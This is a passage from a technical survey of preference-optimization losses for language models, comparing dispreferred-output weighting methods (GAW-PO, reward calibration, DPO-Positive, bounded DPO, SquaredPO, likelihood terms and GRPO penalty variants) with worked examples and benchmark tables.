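The result for Pythia-2.8B is more persuasive. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended answers that corrects for length, the calibrated DPO model won 70.6% of comparisons with the uncalibrated one when DeepSeek V3.2 judged, and 70.1% when GPT-4-Turbo did. Calibrating DIL-BCE, a loss that already tended to stay inside the band, gave a win rate of only 51.4%. The method seems to help where standard training has gone wrong and to do little elsewhere. That is reasonable for a default, but it makes it hard to credit the method with improving a run that was already going well.

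Image generation has similar methods. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images, so their preference losses compare denoising errors instead of log-probabilities. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) scales down the losing image's gradient so that, to first order, a step does not increase the error on the winning image. Adaptive rejection scaling (2025) also shrinks the losing sample's gradient. When the overlap is positive, the largest weight that protects the preferred output is ‖g+‖² / ⟨g+, g-⟩, capped at 1. For the example pair this is 0.667, the top of its range, whereas reward calibration aims for the middle. Choosing the largest weight keeps more suppression but leaves no room for error in the estimate.

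### Weights for single tokens

GAW-PO, from Dutulescu and colleagues, gives each token of the dispreferred answer its own weight. The score s_t of a token is the inner product of its gradient with the gradient of the preferred answer, or with the average gradient of all preferred answers in the dataset if that is larger. A high score means that pushing the token down would work against preferred answers. The weight is

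w_t = σ( −s_t / max |s| )

where the maximum is over the tokens of that answer.

Suppose the question is how many days there are in three weeks. The preferred answer is "3 × 7 = 21" and the dispreferred one "3 × 7 = 24", so only the last token is at fault. With invented scores, and pushes in units of the usual shared coefficient:

| Token | Score | Weight | Net push under DPO | Net push under GAW-PO |
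|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3" | 0.4 | 0.31 | 0 | +0.69 |
| "×" | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0 | +0.60 |
| "7" | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0 | +0.73 |
| "=" | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0 | +0.65 |
| "24" | −0.5 | 0.73 | −1 | −0.73 |

Under DPO, the first four tokens cancel because both answers contain them in the same context. GAW-PO reduces the weight only on the dispreferred side, so the net effect is to train the model towards the correct working. If the answers had diverged earlier, DPO would penalise the correct tokens after the split at full weight, and GAW-PO would penalise them less.

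GAW-PO's weights vary less between tokens than its description suggests. The score divided by its maximum lies between −1 and 1, so every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73, and the largest is at most 2.7 times the smallest. The average weight in the dataset was 0.489, so much of GAW-PO's effect is to roughly halve the dispreferred term.

Dutulescu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs. GAW-PO averaged 41.99 across 11 benchmarks and DPO averaged 41.02, but GAW-PO used a learning rate of 10^−5, five times that of DPO. In a separate comparison where both used the higher rate, they behaved similarly at the larger values of β, so the learning rate may account for some or all of GAW-PO's lead.

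The differences at low β are much larger. At β = 0.002, DPO lost almost all of its ability, while GAW-PO had its best result. Here the team also ran the control that the other three methods lack, a constant weight equal to the average of the learned ones:

| Weights at β = 0.002 | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 47.82 | 75.35 |
| Constant, 0.489 | 45.73 | 62.40 |
| Random, from 0 to 1 | 44.46 | 53.88 |

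The constant weight produced most of the improvement. In DPO-Shift's tests, a weight of about 0.5 gave worse answers than DPO, so the right weight evidently depends on how far β lets the model move. GAW-PO still leads the constant weight by 2.1 points, but by only 1.0 point when HumanEval+, a coding test, is excluded. Its HumanEval+ score may be fragile, because a variant with slightly different reference gradients scored 63.01 on that test while staying close to the original on most others.

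Other methods weight tokens using signals that take less compute or measure something different. TIS-DPO compares each token's probability under two models, one trained or prompted to behave well and the other to behave badly. TI-DPO measures how strongly the output depends on each token, but not whether penalising that token would harm the preferred answer. AAO gives a lower weight to tokens that closely match one in the other answer. Because it ignores context, it can give a low weight to a wrong number when the same number is used correctly in the other answer. In the 11-benchmark comparison, these three methods scored 41.34, 40.91 and 40.52 respectively, and only TIS-DPO beat DPO.

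### Choosing between them

| Method | What lowers the weight | Added cost | New settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACPO | A margin above the length-based target | Simple arithmetic on existing log-ratios | Target per token, two limits |
| Gate-DPO | A low probability for the dispreferred output | Under 5% of training time | Threshold, steepness |
| Reward calibration | A dispreferred gradient larger than the preferred one | About 4% on Mistral-7B with adapters, 18% on Pythia-410M with full training | Momentum of the running average |
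| GAW-PO | A token gradient aligned with preferred answers | 63 GPU-hours once per dataset, against 40 for a training run | Size of the adapter used to measure gradients |

The results for each of these four methods come from the group that proposed it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* describes ACPO but does not run it. Tests by other groups can lead to considerably different conclusions about a method. For example, DPO-Shift nearly matched ACPO on the larger InternVL3 model with a constant weight of 0.95, but barely differed from DPO on Pythia-410M with a scheduled weight.

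A developer should therefore start with a constant weight and keep it as the baseline. If the sizes of the two gradients, measured on a few hundred pairs, drift during training, reward calibration is the most direct response and has the least to tune. Gate-DPO suits datasets where other models or people wrote the dispreferred answers and the model being trained assigns many of them low probability. For maths and code, where a wrong answer often contains mostly correct steps, token weights make the most sense if enough runs will reuse the dataset to justify the preparation. ACPO's adaptive part takes effect on short answers, such as multiple-choice replies about images. For long answers, a constant of 0.95 is simpler and probably close to equivalent.

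Whichever method a developer tries, the training log should record the average weight. A second run with the weight fixed at that average shows whether varying the weight helps.

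## Floors, caps and added likelihood terms

A developer can also leave the dispreferred weight at 1 and change another part of the loss. DPO-Positive penalises the model when a preferred output's probability falls below its reference value. An added likelihood term trains the model to imitate the preferred output. Bounded DPO limits how much the model can reduce the loss by suppressing the dispreferred output. SquaredPO replaces the KL divergence underlying DPO with another measure of drift.

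All four still change how hard training pushes the dispreferred output down relative to pushing the preferred one up. With a constant weight, this ratio is λ. For another loss, we can call the same ratio its effective weight and use it to compare the remedies more easily.

### A penalty below the reference

Pal and colleagues introduced DPO-Positive in *Smaug* (2024). As Cho and colleagues present it, with κ for the strength of the penalty, the loss for one pair is

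L_DPOP = −log σ( β · [ρ(y+) − ρ(y-) − κ · max(0, −ρ(y+))] )

While the preferred output is at least as likely as under the reference policy, the penalty is zero and the loss is the same as DPO's. Below that level, each nat the preferred output loses costs an extra κ nats. With the original setting of κ = 5, the margin becomes

β · [6 · ρ(y+) − ρ(y-)] = 6β · [ρ(y+) − (1/6) · ρ(y-)]

When the preferred output is less likely under the policy than under the reference model, DPO-Positive is the weighted loss with λ = 1/6 and a β six times as large. The effective weight on the dispreferred term is therefore 1/6 in this case and 1 otherwise.

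For the earlier pair, with squared gradient norms of 1 and 4 and an overlap of 1.5, a unit DPO step changes the preferred log-probability by −0.5 and the dispreferred one by −2.5. When the preferred output is below its reference level, the penalty applies and the changes become +4.5 and +5. The preferred log-probability therefore fluctuates around its reference level, with the penalty active on about one step in ten, while the dispreferred one falls by an average of 1.75 per step.

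A constant weight of 0.667 gives the same ratio of pushes, and it is the largest weight that protects the preferred output in this pair. For a single pair, DPO-Positive therefore finds the largest suitable weight without measuring any gradients. In a real batch, updates from other pairs will make this balance less exact.

Preventing the preferred output's probability from falling does not make it rise. Cho and colleagues trained a small network on four prompts, each with four possible responses, two of them unseen. For one prompt, DPO-Positive left the preferred response almost exactly at its starting probability. It also failed to suppress some of the unseen responses.

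The reference level is not a hard floor either. Below it, the loss still improves if the dispreferred output's log-probability falls by more than six nats for each nat that the preferred output's log-probability falls. That ratio is demanding, but the log-probability of a long answer can fall by many nats.

For the Gaussian policy with its preferred action at 0 and its dispreferred action at 1, the DPO-Positive penalty stops the mean from drifting endlessly. If the reference mean is 0.3, the best mean is −0.3, where the preferred action has the same density as under the reference policy. If the reference mean is less than 0.2 away from 0, the best mean is −0.2.

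### A term that imitates the preferred output

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, added supervised fine-tuning on the preferred output to the DPO loss:

L = L_DPO − ω · log π(y+ | x) / |y+|

Here |y+| is the number of tokens in the preferred output and ω is the strength of the term. (The paper calls it α, which in CPL is the temperature.) The paper tested the loss on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with Llama-2-70B-Chat. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs of one solution that reached the right answer and one that did not.

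| Training | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Imitation of the dataset's solutions | 63.5% |
| Imitation of the preferred solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| DPO after imitation of the preferred solutions | 60.3% |
| DPO with the likelihood term, ω = 1 | 73.1% |
| The same, after four rounds with new pairs | 81.6% |

The log-probabilities help explain the 11-point gain over DPO. Imitation alone made the incorrect solutions almost as likely as the correct ones, because they have much in common. DPO without the likelihood term lowered the log-probability of correct solutions, especially when it followed imitation. Adding that term to the loss made correct solutions more likely and incorrect ones less likely. The gap between them grew in every DPO run, with or without the term.

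The model is old, but the 61.8% and 73.1% runs used the same pairs, so the comparison is clean in that respect. Later work is less informative about the term itself. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studies a version of DPO with such a term and finds that the likelihood of preferred answers largely stopped falling, but it includes no run without the term.

Cho and colleagues object that the likelihood term takes over training. In their formula the term is not divided by length, so with ω = 1 and β = 0.1 it pushes the preferred output up with a constant strength of 1, while DPO's own push starts at 0.05 and shrinks. Dividing by length changes this a great deal. The table gives the effective weight on the dispreferred output as the DPO margin grows:

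| Preferred output | Margin 0 | Margin 2 | Margin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| 100 tokens | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| 30 tokens | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Any length, no division | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

With division by length, the loss starts close to DPO and turns into imitation as the model learns to rank the pair, whereas without it the loss is nearly pure imitation from the first step. Anyone copying a value of ω from a paper therefore needs to know which formula the paper uses.

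Dividing the likelihood term by length also weakens the floor it provides. The average DPO loss starts at 0.693 and cannot fall below zero, so the likelihood term can rise by at most 0.693 while the total loss stays below its starting value. With ω = 1 and no division by length, the average preferred output can lose at most 0.69 nats. With division, the limit is 0.69 nats per token, or about 208 nats for 300-token answers, which is a very weak guarantee. In practice, the term works through an upward pull on the preferred output's likelihood that does not fade as the margin grows.

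### One pair under both losses

Unlike the likelihood term, DPO-Positive depends on the preferred output's log-probability relative to the reference. Suppose the pair with squared norms of 1 and 4 has 100-token answers, with β = 0.1, κ = 5 and ω = 1 divided by length. In both states below, the ordinary margin is 2. The last two columns give the change in each log-probability after one step at the same learning rate.

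| Log-ratios of y+ and y- | Loss | Preferred | Dispreferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 and −15 | DPO-Positive | −0.006 | −0.030 |
| +5 and −15 | DPO with likelihood term | +0.004 | −0.015 |
| −5 and −25 | DPO-Positive | +0.280 | +0.311 |
| −5 and −25 | DPO with likelihood term | +0.004 | −0.015 |

When the preferred output is above its reference level, DPO-Positive lets training undo some of the gain, while the likelihood term keeps increasing it. When the preferred output is below that level, DPO-Positive raises it about 70 times as fast, but raises the dispreferred output slightly faster.

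The two losses also differ when the answers in a pair are identical, like the two "Female." answers in UltraFeedback. DPO-Positive leaves the answer's probability unchanged when it equals the reference model's, but the likelihood term still raises it, which helps or harms the model depending on whether the answer is right.

### A cap on the gain from suppression

Bounded DPO, the method that Cho and colleagues propose, changes the dispreferred term. In place of the trained model's probability for y-, it uses a mixture of the trained model and the reference policy:

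π_mix(y-) = η · π(y-) + (1 − η) · π_ref(y-)

They write λ for the mixing share η, which is not a dispreferred weight. In log-ratios, the loss is

L_BDPO = −log σ( β · [ρ(y+) − log(η · e^ρ(y-) + 1 − η)] )

When the probability of y- falls to zero, 1 − η remains inside the logarithm. With η = 0.5, lowering it can therefore add at most β · 0.69 to the margin. In the three-output example with (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) as the reference policy and β = 1, moving to (0.04, 0.001, 0.959) cuts the DPO loss from 0.693 to 0.049 but raises the bounded loss from 0.693 to 2.14.

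Cho and colleagues prove that if the loss on a single pair never rises during training, the preferred output keeps at least a fraction 1 − η of its reference probability. They also prove that the only optimum for a single pair gives the preferred output a probability of 1. The floor extends to averages because −log σ is convex. If the average loss over a dataset is below its starting value, the average margin is above zero, so with η = 0.5 the average preferred log-ratio is above −0.69, although the log-ratio for individual pairs can still fall below that.

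The price of the cap is that suppression soon stops. With η = 0.5, the effective weight is σ(ρ(y-)):

| Log-ratio of y- | Effective weight |
|---|---|
| +1 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.27 |
| −3 | 0.05 |
| −10 | 0.00005 |

For the pair with squared norms of 1 and 4, the dispreferred output's log-probability stops falling when the output's effective weight reaches 0.375, only half a nat below the reference, while the preferred output's log-probability continues to rise. Half a nat is a meaningful change for a one-word answer but negligible for an essay, so on long answers bounded DPO mostly raises the probability of preferred outputs.

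In the 100-epoch run on 1% of UltraFeedback, DPO lowered the probability of both answers, while bounded DPO, DPO-Positive and the likelihood term all raised the probability of the preferred answers and lowered that of the dispreferred ones. The KL divergence from the reference policy was 372 for DPO, 347 with the likelihood term, 240 for DPO-Positive and 177 for bounded DPO. When asked to solve X² + 3 = 12, the models trained with DPO and with the likelihood term repeated themselves. The DPO-Positive model answered 0.8, and the bounded DPO model reached the correct answers, 3 and −3, despite a muddled step. One question after such heavy repetition of the data is weak evidence about ordinary training, but the result shows that raising the probability of preferred answers does not prevent overfitting.

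### A different divergence

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* changes the penalty from which DPO is derived. An f-divergence measures drift as

D_f = Σ_y π_ref(y) · f(t), where t = π(y) / π_ref(y)

The KL divergence uses f(t) = t · log t. Replacing it with another suitable function gives the loss −log σ(β · f′(t+) − β · f′(t-)), where t+ and t- are the ratios for the two outputs and f′ is the derivative of f. SquaredPO uses f(t) = (log t)² / 2, which leads to

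L_SquaredPO = −log σ( β · [ρ(y+) · e^−ρ(y+) − ρ(y-) · e^−ρ(y-)] )

The choice rests on where f has its minimum. The paper proves that the same loss follows whether the drift penalty covers every possible output or only the compared ones. If it covers only the compared ones, probability can move to unseen outputs at no cost. Now suppose some unseen output has a reward at least as high as the compared outputs. An optimal policy then takes probability from each compared output until

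f′(t) = −(reward gap) / β

where the gap is how far that output's reward is below the best unseen one. At the minimum of f the derivative is zero, so every compared output ends at or below the minimum. For the KL divergence the minimum is at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. Even with no reward gap, the preferred output must lose a full nat. Avoiding this forced loss requires a minimum at t = 1 or higher, and SquaredPO has its minimum at exactly 1.

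The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it removes only the loss that occurs without a reward gap. Solving the equation for larger gaps gives the number of nats that a compared output loses:

| Reward gap divided by β | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.28 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 11 | 10.0 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 101 | 100 | 3.39 |

SquaredPO meets the condition but still lets the preferred output's probability fall whenever a better unseen output exists, though by much less than DPO does. The analysis also covers only optimal policies, not how training reaches them.

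The SquaredPO formula suggests another reason for the smaller falls. The factor e^−ρ makes a suppressed output count for much more in the margin. At β = 0.01, as in the experiments, DPO's two log-ratios must move 460 nats apart before the shared sigmoid factor drops to 1%. Under SquaredPO, it drops that far when the dispreferred output is only 4.6 nats below the reference, if the preferred one has not moved. Until then the effective weight is above 1, and it is 5.4 when the preferred output is at the reference and the dispreferred one is a nat below. SquaredPO seems to limit displacement by ending the updates early rather than by favouring the preferred output. The margin also shrinks if the preferred log-ratio rises above one nat, so this loss is unsuitable for making preferred outputs much more likely.

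In the earlier experiment on Reddit summaries, SquaredPO kept its win rate over four epochs while DPO's collapsed. After one epoch, though, SquaredPO had no advantage. It scored 29.2% on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 and 7.924 on MT-Bench, compared with 29.6% and 7.925 for DPO. The preferred summaries still lost probability under SquaredPO, but the most extreme falls disappeared.

A smaller test used Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct and UltraFeedback. Of the preferred answers that became less likely in the first epoch, 35.57% kept becoming less likely through the fourth under DPO, compared with 1.64% under SquaredPO. The test used standard DPO settings, so tuning them for SquaredPO might improve its results. But the paper does not include a DPO run with a much higher β, which would also have stopped updating earlier.

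### Head-to-head results

Several groups have compared these losses on the same data. The scores are percentages, and each row has its own model and training set.

| Test and model | DPO | DPO-Positive | Likelihood term | Bounded DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-2-70B-Chat | 61.8 | – | 73.1 | – |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27.45 | 29.04 | 26.91 | 29.95 |
| GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-parameter model | 49.76 | 53.62 | – | – |
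| IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.25 | 26.46 | 25.95 | 27.15 |
| IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.73 | 72.46 | 73.53 | 74.28 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 with length correction, Llama-3-8B | 9.37 | 4.53 | 4.25 | – |

The Qwen results come from Cho and colleagues. Bounded DPO leads in all three rows, but they ran each configuration once and reported the best combination of learning rate and epochs for each loss. IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, has 541 prompts, so at 20% accuracy the standard error on the share of prompts answered correctly is 1.7 points. That is about as large as bounded DPO's lead over DPO on the smaller model.

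*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 variants of DPO, using five random seeds for each. DPO-Positive beat DPO by 3.85 points, with a p-value of 0.019. The study made 19 such comparisons, so it required a p-value below 0.0026. Only SimPO met that threshold, and it did worse than DPO. The DPO-Positive result is encouraging for someone who already had a reason to try the method, but it would be weak grounds for picking it from a list of 20.

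The AlpacaEval row comes from *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, in which Pang, Zhu and colleagues tested remedies for displacement on UltraFeedback. Every existing remedy did worse than plain DPO:

| Method | Win rate with length correction | Plain win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.73 | 10.19 |
| DPO | 9.37 | 16.77 |
| DPO on the 90% of pairs selected by CHES | 8.13 | 13.91 |
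| DPO on the 50% selected by CHES | 6.16 | 11.93 |
| Cal-DPO | 4.56 | 7.45 |
| DPO-Positive | 4.53 | 4.04 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 4.25 | 8.45 |
| MixDPO | 14.42 | 36.65 |

The team that proposed MixDPO, a combination of DPO and imitation, downloaded the DPO model from another team's release but trained the rival remedies itself. The paper does not list the strengths of the added terms, and poor settings could explain why three of the remedies left the plain win rate below its starting point.

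Another explanation is the quality of the preferred answers. On GSM8K, every preferred solution reached the right answer, so imitating it was safe, whereas UltraFeedback's preferred answers only had to be rated higher than the answers they were paired with. When Pang, Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B only to imitate UltraFeedback's preferred answers, its length-corrected win rate was 0.27%. Preserving or raising the likelihood of such answers has little value, and a likelihood term can pull the model towards them.

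Neither Cho and colleagues nor Pang, Zhu and colleagues tested a smaller dispreferred weight, so their results can't be used to rank these remedies against it. The earlier comparisons of a smaller weight with an imitation term in CPL, and with Cal-DPO on Pythia-410M, are too limited to establish which approach works better.

### Published recipes for open models

Some large open models have been trained with the likelihood term. Pang, Zhu and colleagues cite the 2024 report on Meta's Llama 3 as a source for adding a term of this kind, and Cho and colleagues cite NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, from the same year, for DPO with the likelihood term. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows that adding the term to an ordinary DPO run in the TRL library takes only one setting, `rpo_alpha`.

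Both citations are brief and concern models from 2024. They are evidence that developers have used the likelihood term at scale, but they don't show how common it is in 2026 or whether any recipe uses a smaller weight on dispreferred outputs.

### When to use them instead of a smaller weight

The likelihood term is the better choice when the preferred outputs are good enough to copy, such as checked solutions to maths or coding problems. It keeps the full push against the dispreferred output, whereas a smaller weight on that output weakens the push. The likelihood term also suits pairs with a negative gradient overlap because, at the same learning rate, it makes the probability of their preferred outputs rise faster, while a smaller weight slows the rise. For chat data with mediocre preferred answers, a weight of 0.95 is a safer first attempt.

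DPO-Positive makes more sense than a constant weight when displacement affects only some pairs. Its penalty applies to a pair only when the preferred output becomes less likely than it was under the reference model, while a constant weight reduces suppression of the dispreferred output in every pair, including those that standard DPO handles well. The penalty is unlikely to help much if the preferred outputs need to become more likely than they were at the start of training.

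Bounded DPO has the strongest floor. It works best on short answers, where a change of a nat or less in the dispreferred output's log-probability matters. It hardly suppresses the dispreferred output on long answers. SquaredPO is worth trying if a run has to last several epochs at a low β, but stopping earlier or raising β is easier and should come first.

DPO-Positive, bounded DPO and SquaredPO need a reference policy to define their floor, cap or divergence. For CPL and other losses that have no reference policy, the options are a smaller weight on the dispreferred output or an added likelihood term.

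## What is lost when the dispreferred term is too weak

Most of the remedies above weaken the push on the dispreferred output, at least relative to the push on the preferred one. Taken too far, this discards the part of the data that shows what made the worse output worse. At λ = 0 none of it remains, and the DPO loss for a pair becomes

L = −log σ( β · ρ(y+) )

Without the dispreferred term, the gradient equals that of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred output, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the output becomes more likely. At β = 0.1, the factor reaches 1% once the output's log-probability has risen by 46 nats. For a 300-token answer that began at −1 nat per token, this raises the average token probability only from 37% to 43%. In CPL without a reference policy, the factor never drops below one half, because a text's log-probability cannot exceed zero, so training amounts to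 ordinary imitation throughout.

When the dispreferred term is too weak, the comparisons only select which outputs to copy. Training would still push the policy towards a robot segment that won one of its ten comparisons, about a tenth as strongly as towards one that won all ten, and the nine losses would have no effect.

### One wrong step

*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) includes two answers to a question about how many odd primes there are below 30. Both list the primes correctly. The correct answer then lists the odd numbers, continuing past 29, and the two lists share nine numbers. The wrong answer stops its list of odd numbers at 27, so it misses 29 and gives a total of eight.

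In a simplified version, two answers share 20 tokens and then end in "9" or "8". Each shared token has a probability of 0.8, one alternative and its own free logits. At the last position, "9" and "8" each have a probability of 0.2, and "So", which would continue the explanation, has 0.6. The unembeddings are (1, 0.2) for "9", (1, −0.2) for "8" and (−1, 0) for "So", so the first coordinate separates digits from words and the second separates the two digits. The table gives the first-order changes in log-probability per unit step.

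| λ | Shared tokens, total | "9" | "8" | Gap between the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.08 | −0.08 | +0.16 |
| 0.5 | +0.80 | +0.78 | +0.66 | +0.12 |
| 0 | +1.60 | +1.48 | +1.40 | +0.08 |

Imitation trains the model to produce the shared working and end with a digit, which raises the likelihood of "8" almost as much as that of "9". The gap between the right and wrong answers widens only half as fast as at λ = 1. The model learns faster from imitation if it does not yet know the working or the format. But if it knows both and keeps miscounting, imitation mostly reinforces what it can already do.

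The disentanglement band for this pair runs only from 0.97 to 1.03. Even a weight of 0.95 makes both answers more likely, though the wrong answer gains only from its 20 correct tokens, which does no harm in itself. Below about 0.946, the wrong digit also becomes more likely.

### Preference losses against imitation

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred outputs alone. They began with artificial tasks in which the reward depended only on an answer's length. When shorter was always better, DPO produced much shorter answers than supervised fine-tuning did. When the best length was the dataset's average, the two methods performed about equally.

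A likely reason is that imitation can at best reproduce the preferred answers, whereas pushing the model away from long answers can make its answers shorter than those it saw in training. If so, DPO does better because it moves probability to unseen outputs. Tajwar and colleagues note that, in general, such extrapolation can produce good or bad responses.

In experiments on real preference data, Pythia-1.4B was trained on AlpacaFarm and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, and separate reward models scored the results. DPO improved the score more than imitation on both datasets. Imitation raised the log-probability of both preferred and dispreferred answers and left almost no gap between them. DPO opened a larger gap on both datasets. On AlpacaFarm, it also made both answers less likely, but the DPO model still scored higher than the imitation model, which did not show this displacement.

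DPO differs from imitation in more than lowering the likelihood of dispreferred answers. Tajwar and colleagues isolated the effect of this better in a toy problem with ten-token answers. They took a method that imitates the best of several samples and added only a term that lowers the likelihood of dispreferred answers. The added term closed most of the gap between imitation and IPO, a loss related to DPO.

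They also prove that for any model there is some dataset on which a negative term leaves a gap at least as wide as imitation would. If the gradient overlap is zero or negative on average, the negative term also helps the preferred output. The proof shows only that such a dataset exists, and most UltraFeedback pairs have a positive overlap, so the result does not describe the typical pair there.

Other comparisons with imitation have had mixed results. Imitating the model's own correct solutions beat DPO on GSM8K, but imitating preferred answers did far worse than DPO on UltraFeedback in the 2026 tests by Pang, Zhu and colleagues. One reason may be that imitation does best on answers the model is already fairly likely to produce, as it did in the artificial tasks. The GSM8K solutions fit that description because they came from the model itself, while UltraFeedback's answers came from other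 models.

In the programming experiments of *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, also from 2026, using real failed programs as dispreferred outputs helped, while using gibberish added little beyond what further imitation would provide. The benefit therefore depended on what the dispreferred output contained and did not come simply from having a second term in the loss.

A developer who lowers λ should compare the run with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred outputs as well as with standard DPO. If the run does no better than supervised fine-tuning, the dispreferred term is contributing little and λ may be too low.

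### Training on wrong answers only

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks provides a second source of evidence. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training raises the probability of the right answers and lowers the probability of the wrong ones. Researchers can switch off either of these two updates.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 maths problems, sampling eight answers to each. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the model solved in one attempt and the percentage it solved at least once in 256 attempts. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a widely used algorithm that learns from both halves.

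| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, right answers at weight 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

A model trained only by penalising wrong answers scored within a point of GRPO on MATH when given one attempt per problem. Its answers also stayed varied, whereas a model trained only on right answers solved fewer problems in 256 attempts than it had before training. The AIME differences are less reliable because that test has 30 problems, so a 6.6-point difference is only two problems.

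In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, performance declined when training on wrong answers alone continued for hundreds of steps, but adding right answers at a weight of 0.1 prevented this. Their result is also limited to Qwen models, which already reason well about maths, and penalising errors works best when the model's next most likely answer is a good one.

Penalties alone can work here because every sampled answer is either right or wrong, so lowering the total probability of wrong answers raises that of right ones. For example, suppose a policy with free logits gives three outputs probabilities of (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), and only the first output is right. Averaged over samples from this policy, rewarding right answers changes the logits in proportion to (+0.24, −0.18, −0.06), and penalising wrong answers changes them by the same amounts. The changes match because subtracting a constant from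 every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged if the samples come from the current model, a standard result restated in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025).

The differences in the table must therefore come from factors this average leaves out, such as the use of only eight samples per problem and several updates per batch. This fits Zhu and colleagues' account of diversity. Rewarding one right answer takes probability from every other answer, including right ones the model did not sample, while penalising one wrong answer returns probability to the others in proportion to how likely they already were.

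Problems on which every sampled answer is wrong provide further evidence that failures carry information. GRPO learns nothing from these answers, because none beats the average. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested methods that penalise them and give more weight to hard problems in general. These methods raised one model's accuracy on arithmetic puzzles from 2.5% to about 80%, compared with 74% for GRPO. The paper found no meaningful difference for models already fine-tuned to reason. Penalties may account for only part of the gain, because the methods also amplify the rare right answers on hard problems.

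### Penalties that hold back right answers

Deng and colleagues found the opposite problem in the same kind of training. They took one maths question at a time, sampled eight answers, made a single GRPO update and measured how the log-probability of the right answers changed. For many questions it barely rose, and for some it fell. When they removed the penalties on wrong answers, many of these gains became several times larger.

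GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If six are right, the weights are +0.58 and −1.73. The total upward and downward weights are always equal, so GRPO resembles λ = 1 for a group. Removing the negative weights corresponds to λ = 0.

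Right answers gained least when the wrong ones were nearly right, as in the example about primes. Some answers marked wrong had the right number in an unexpected format. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), which studies models that use search tools, derives a similar condition and adds that improbable wrong answers make the problem worse.

Removing the penalties did not improve the final model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 41.14 over five maths tests with GRPO and 39.84 without penalties. One AIME problem accounts for about half of that gap, so the result is weak evidence that penalties help, but it does not support dropping them.

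Deng and colleagues instead removed penalties only from the tokens in wrong answers that did most to hold back the likelihood of right ones. In the example, these included correct terms such as "odd" and "prime". The average rose to 41.94, although a single AIME problem again accounts for most of the gain. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the average rose from 33.88 to 36.30, entirely because of five more correct answers on a 40-question test. The log-probability measurements support targeting tokens more strongly than the benchmark scores do, since removing penalties from the same number of random tokens raised the likelihood of right answers only modestly.

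### Samples from an older model

Many systems train on answers that an earlier version of the model wrote. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) studies this case by subtracting an adjustable baseline V from every reward. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, each right answer has a weight of 1 − V and each wrong one a weight of −V. The size of the negative weight relative to the positive one is V / (1 − V), which is 1 at V = 0.5, one-third at V = 0.25 and zero at V = 0.

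Arnal and colleagues prove that the policy improves when the baseline V is no higher than the expected reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, this condition means the total push on right answers is at least as strong as that on wrong ones. They conclude that training on older samples should favour successes over failures, while training on fresh samples can safely use both. Their experiments on a simple choice problem and on language models support this.

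*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports an outside test of training with a lowered baseline, which averaged 48.4 over seven maths tests, compared with 46.4 for GRPO. It scored 9 points higher than GRPO on MATH500 but 4.5 lower on AMC23 and 4.3 lower on AIME 2025. GRPO differs in other ways too, so the baseline may not explain all of these differences.

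According to *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026), lowering the baseline amounts to adding a term that imitates the older model's answers, both right and wrong. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* objects that a baseline low enough to guarantee stability has to match the lowest reward, which removes the wrong answers from training.

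A dispreferred weight does the same thing to a pair, as one can see by splitting its gradient:

g+ − λ · g- = (1 + λ)/2 · (g+ − g-) + (1 − λ)/2 · (g+ + g-)

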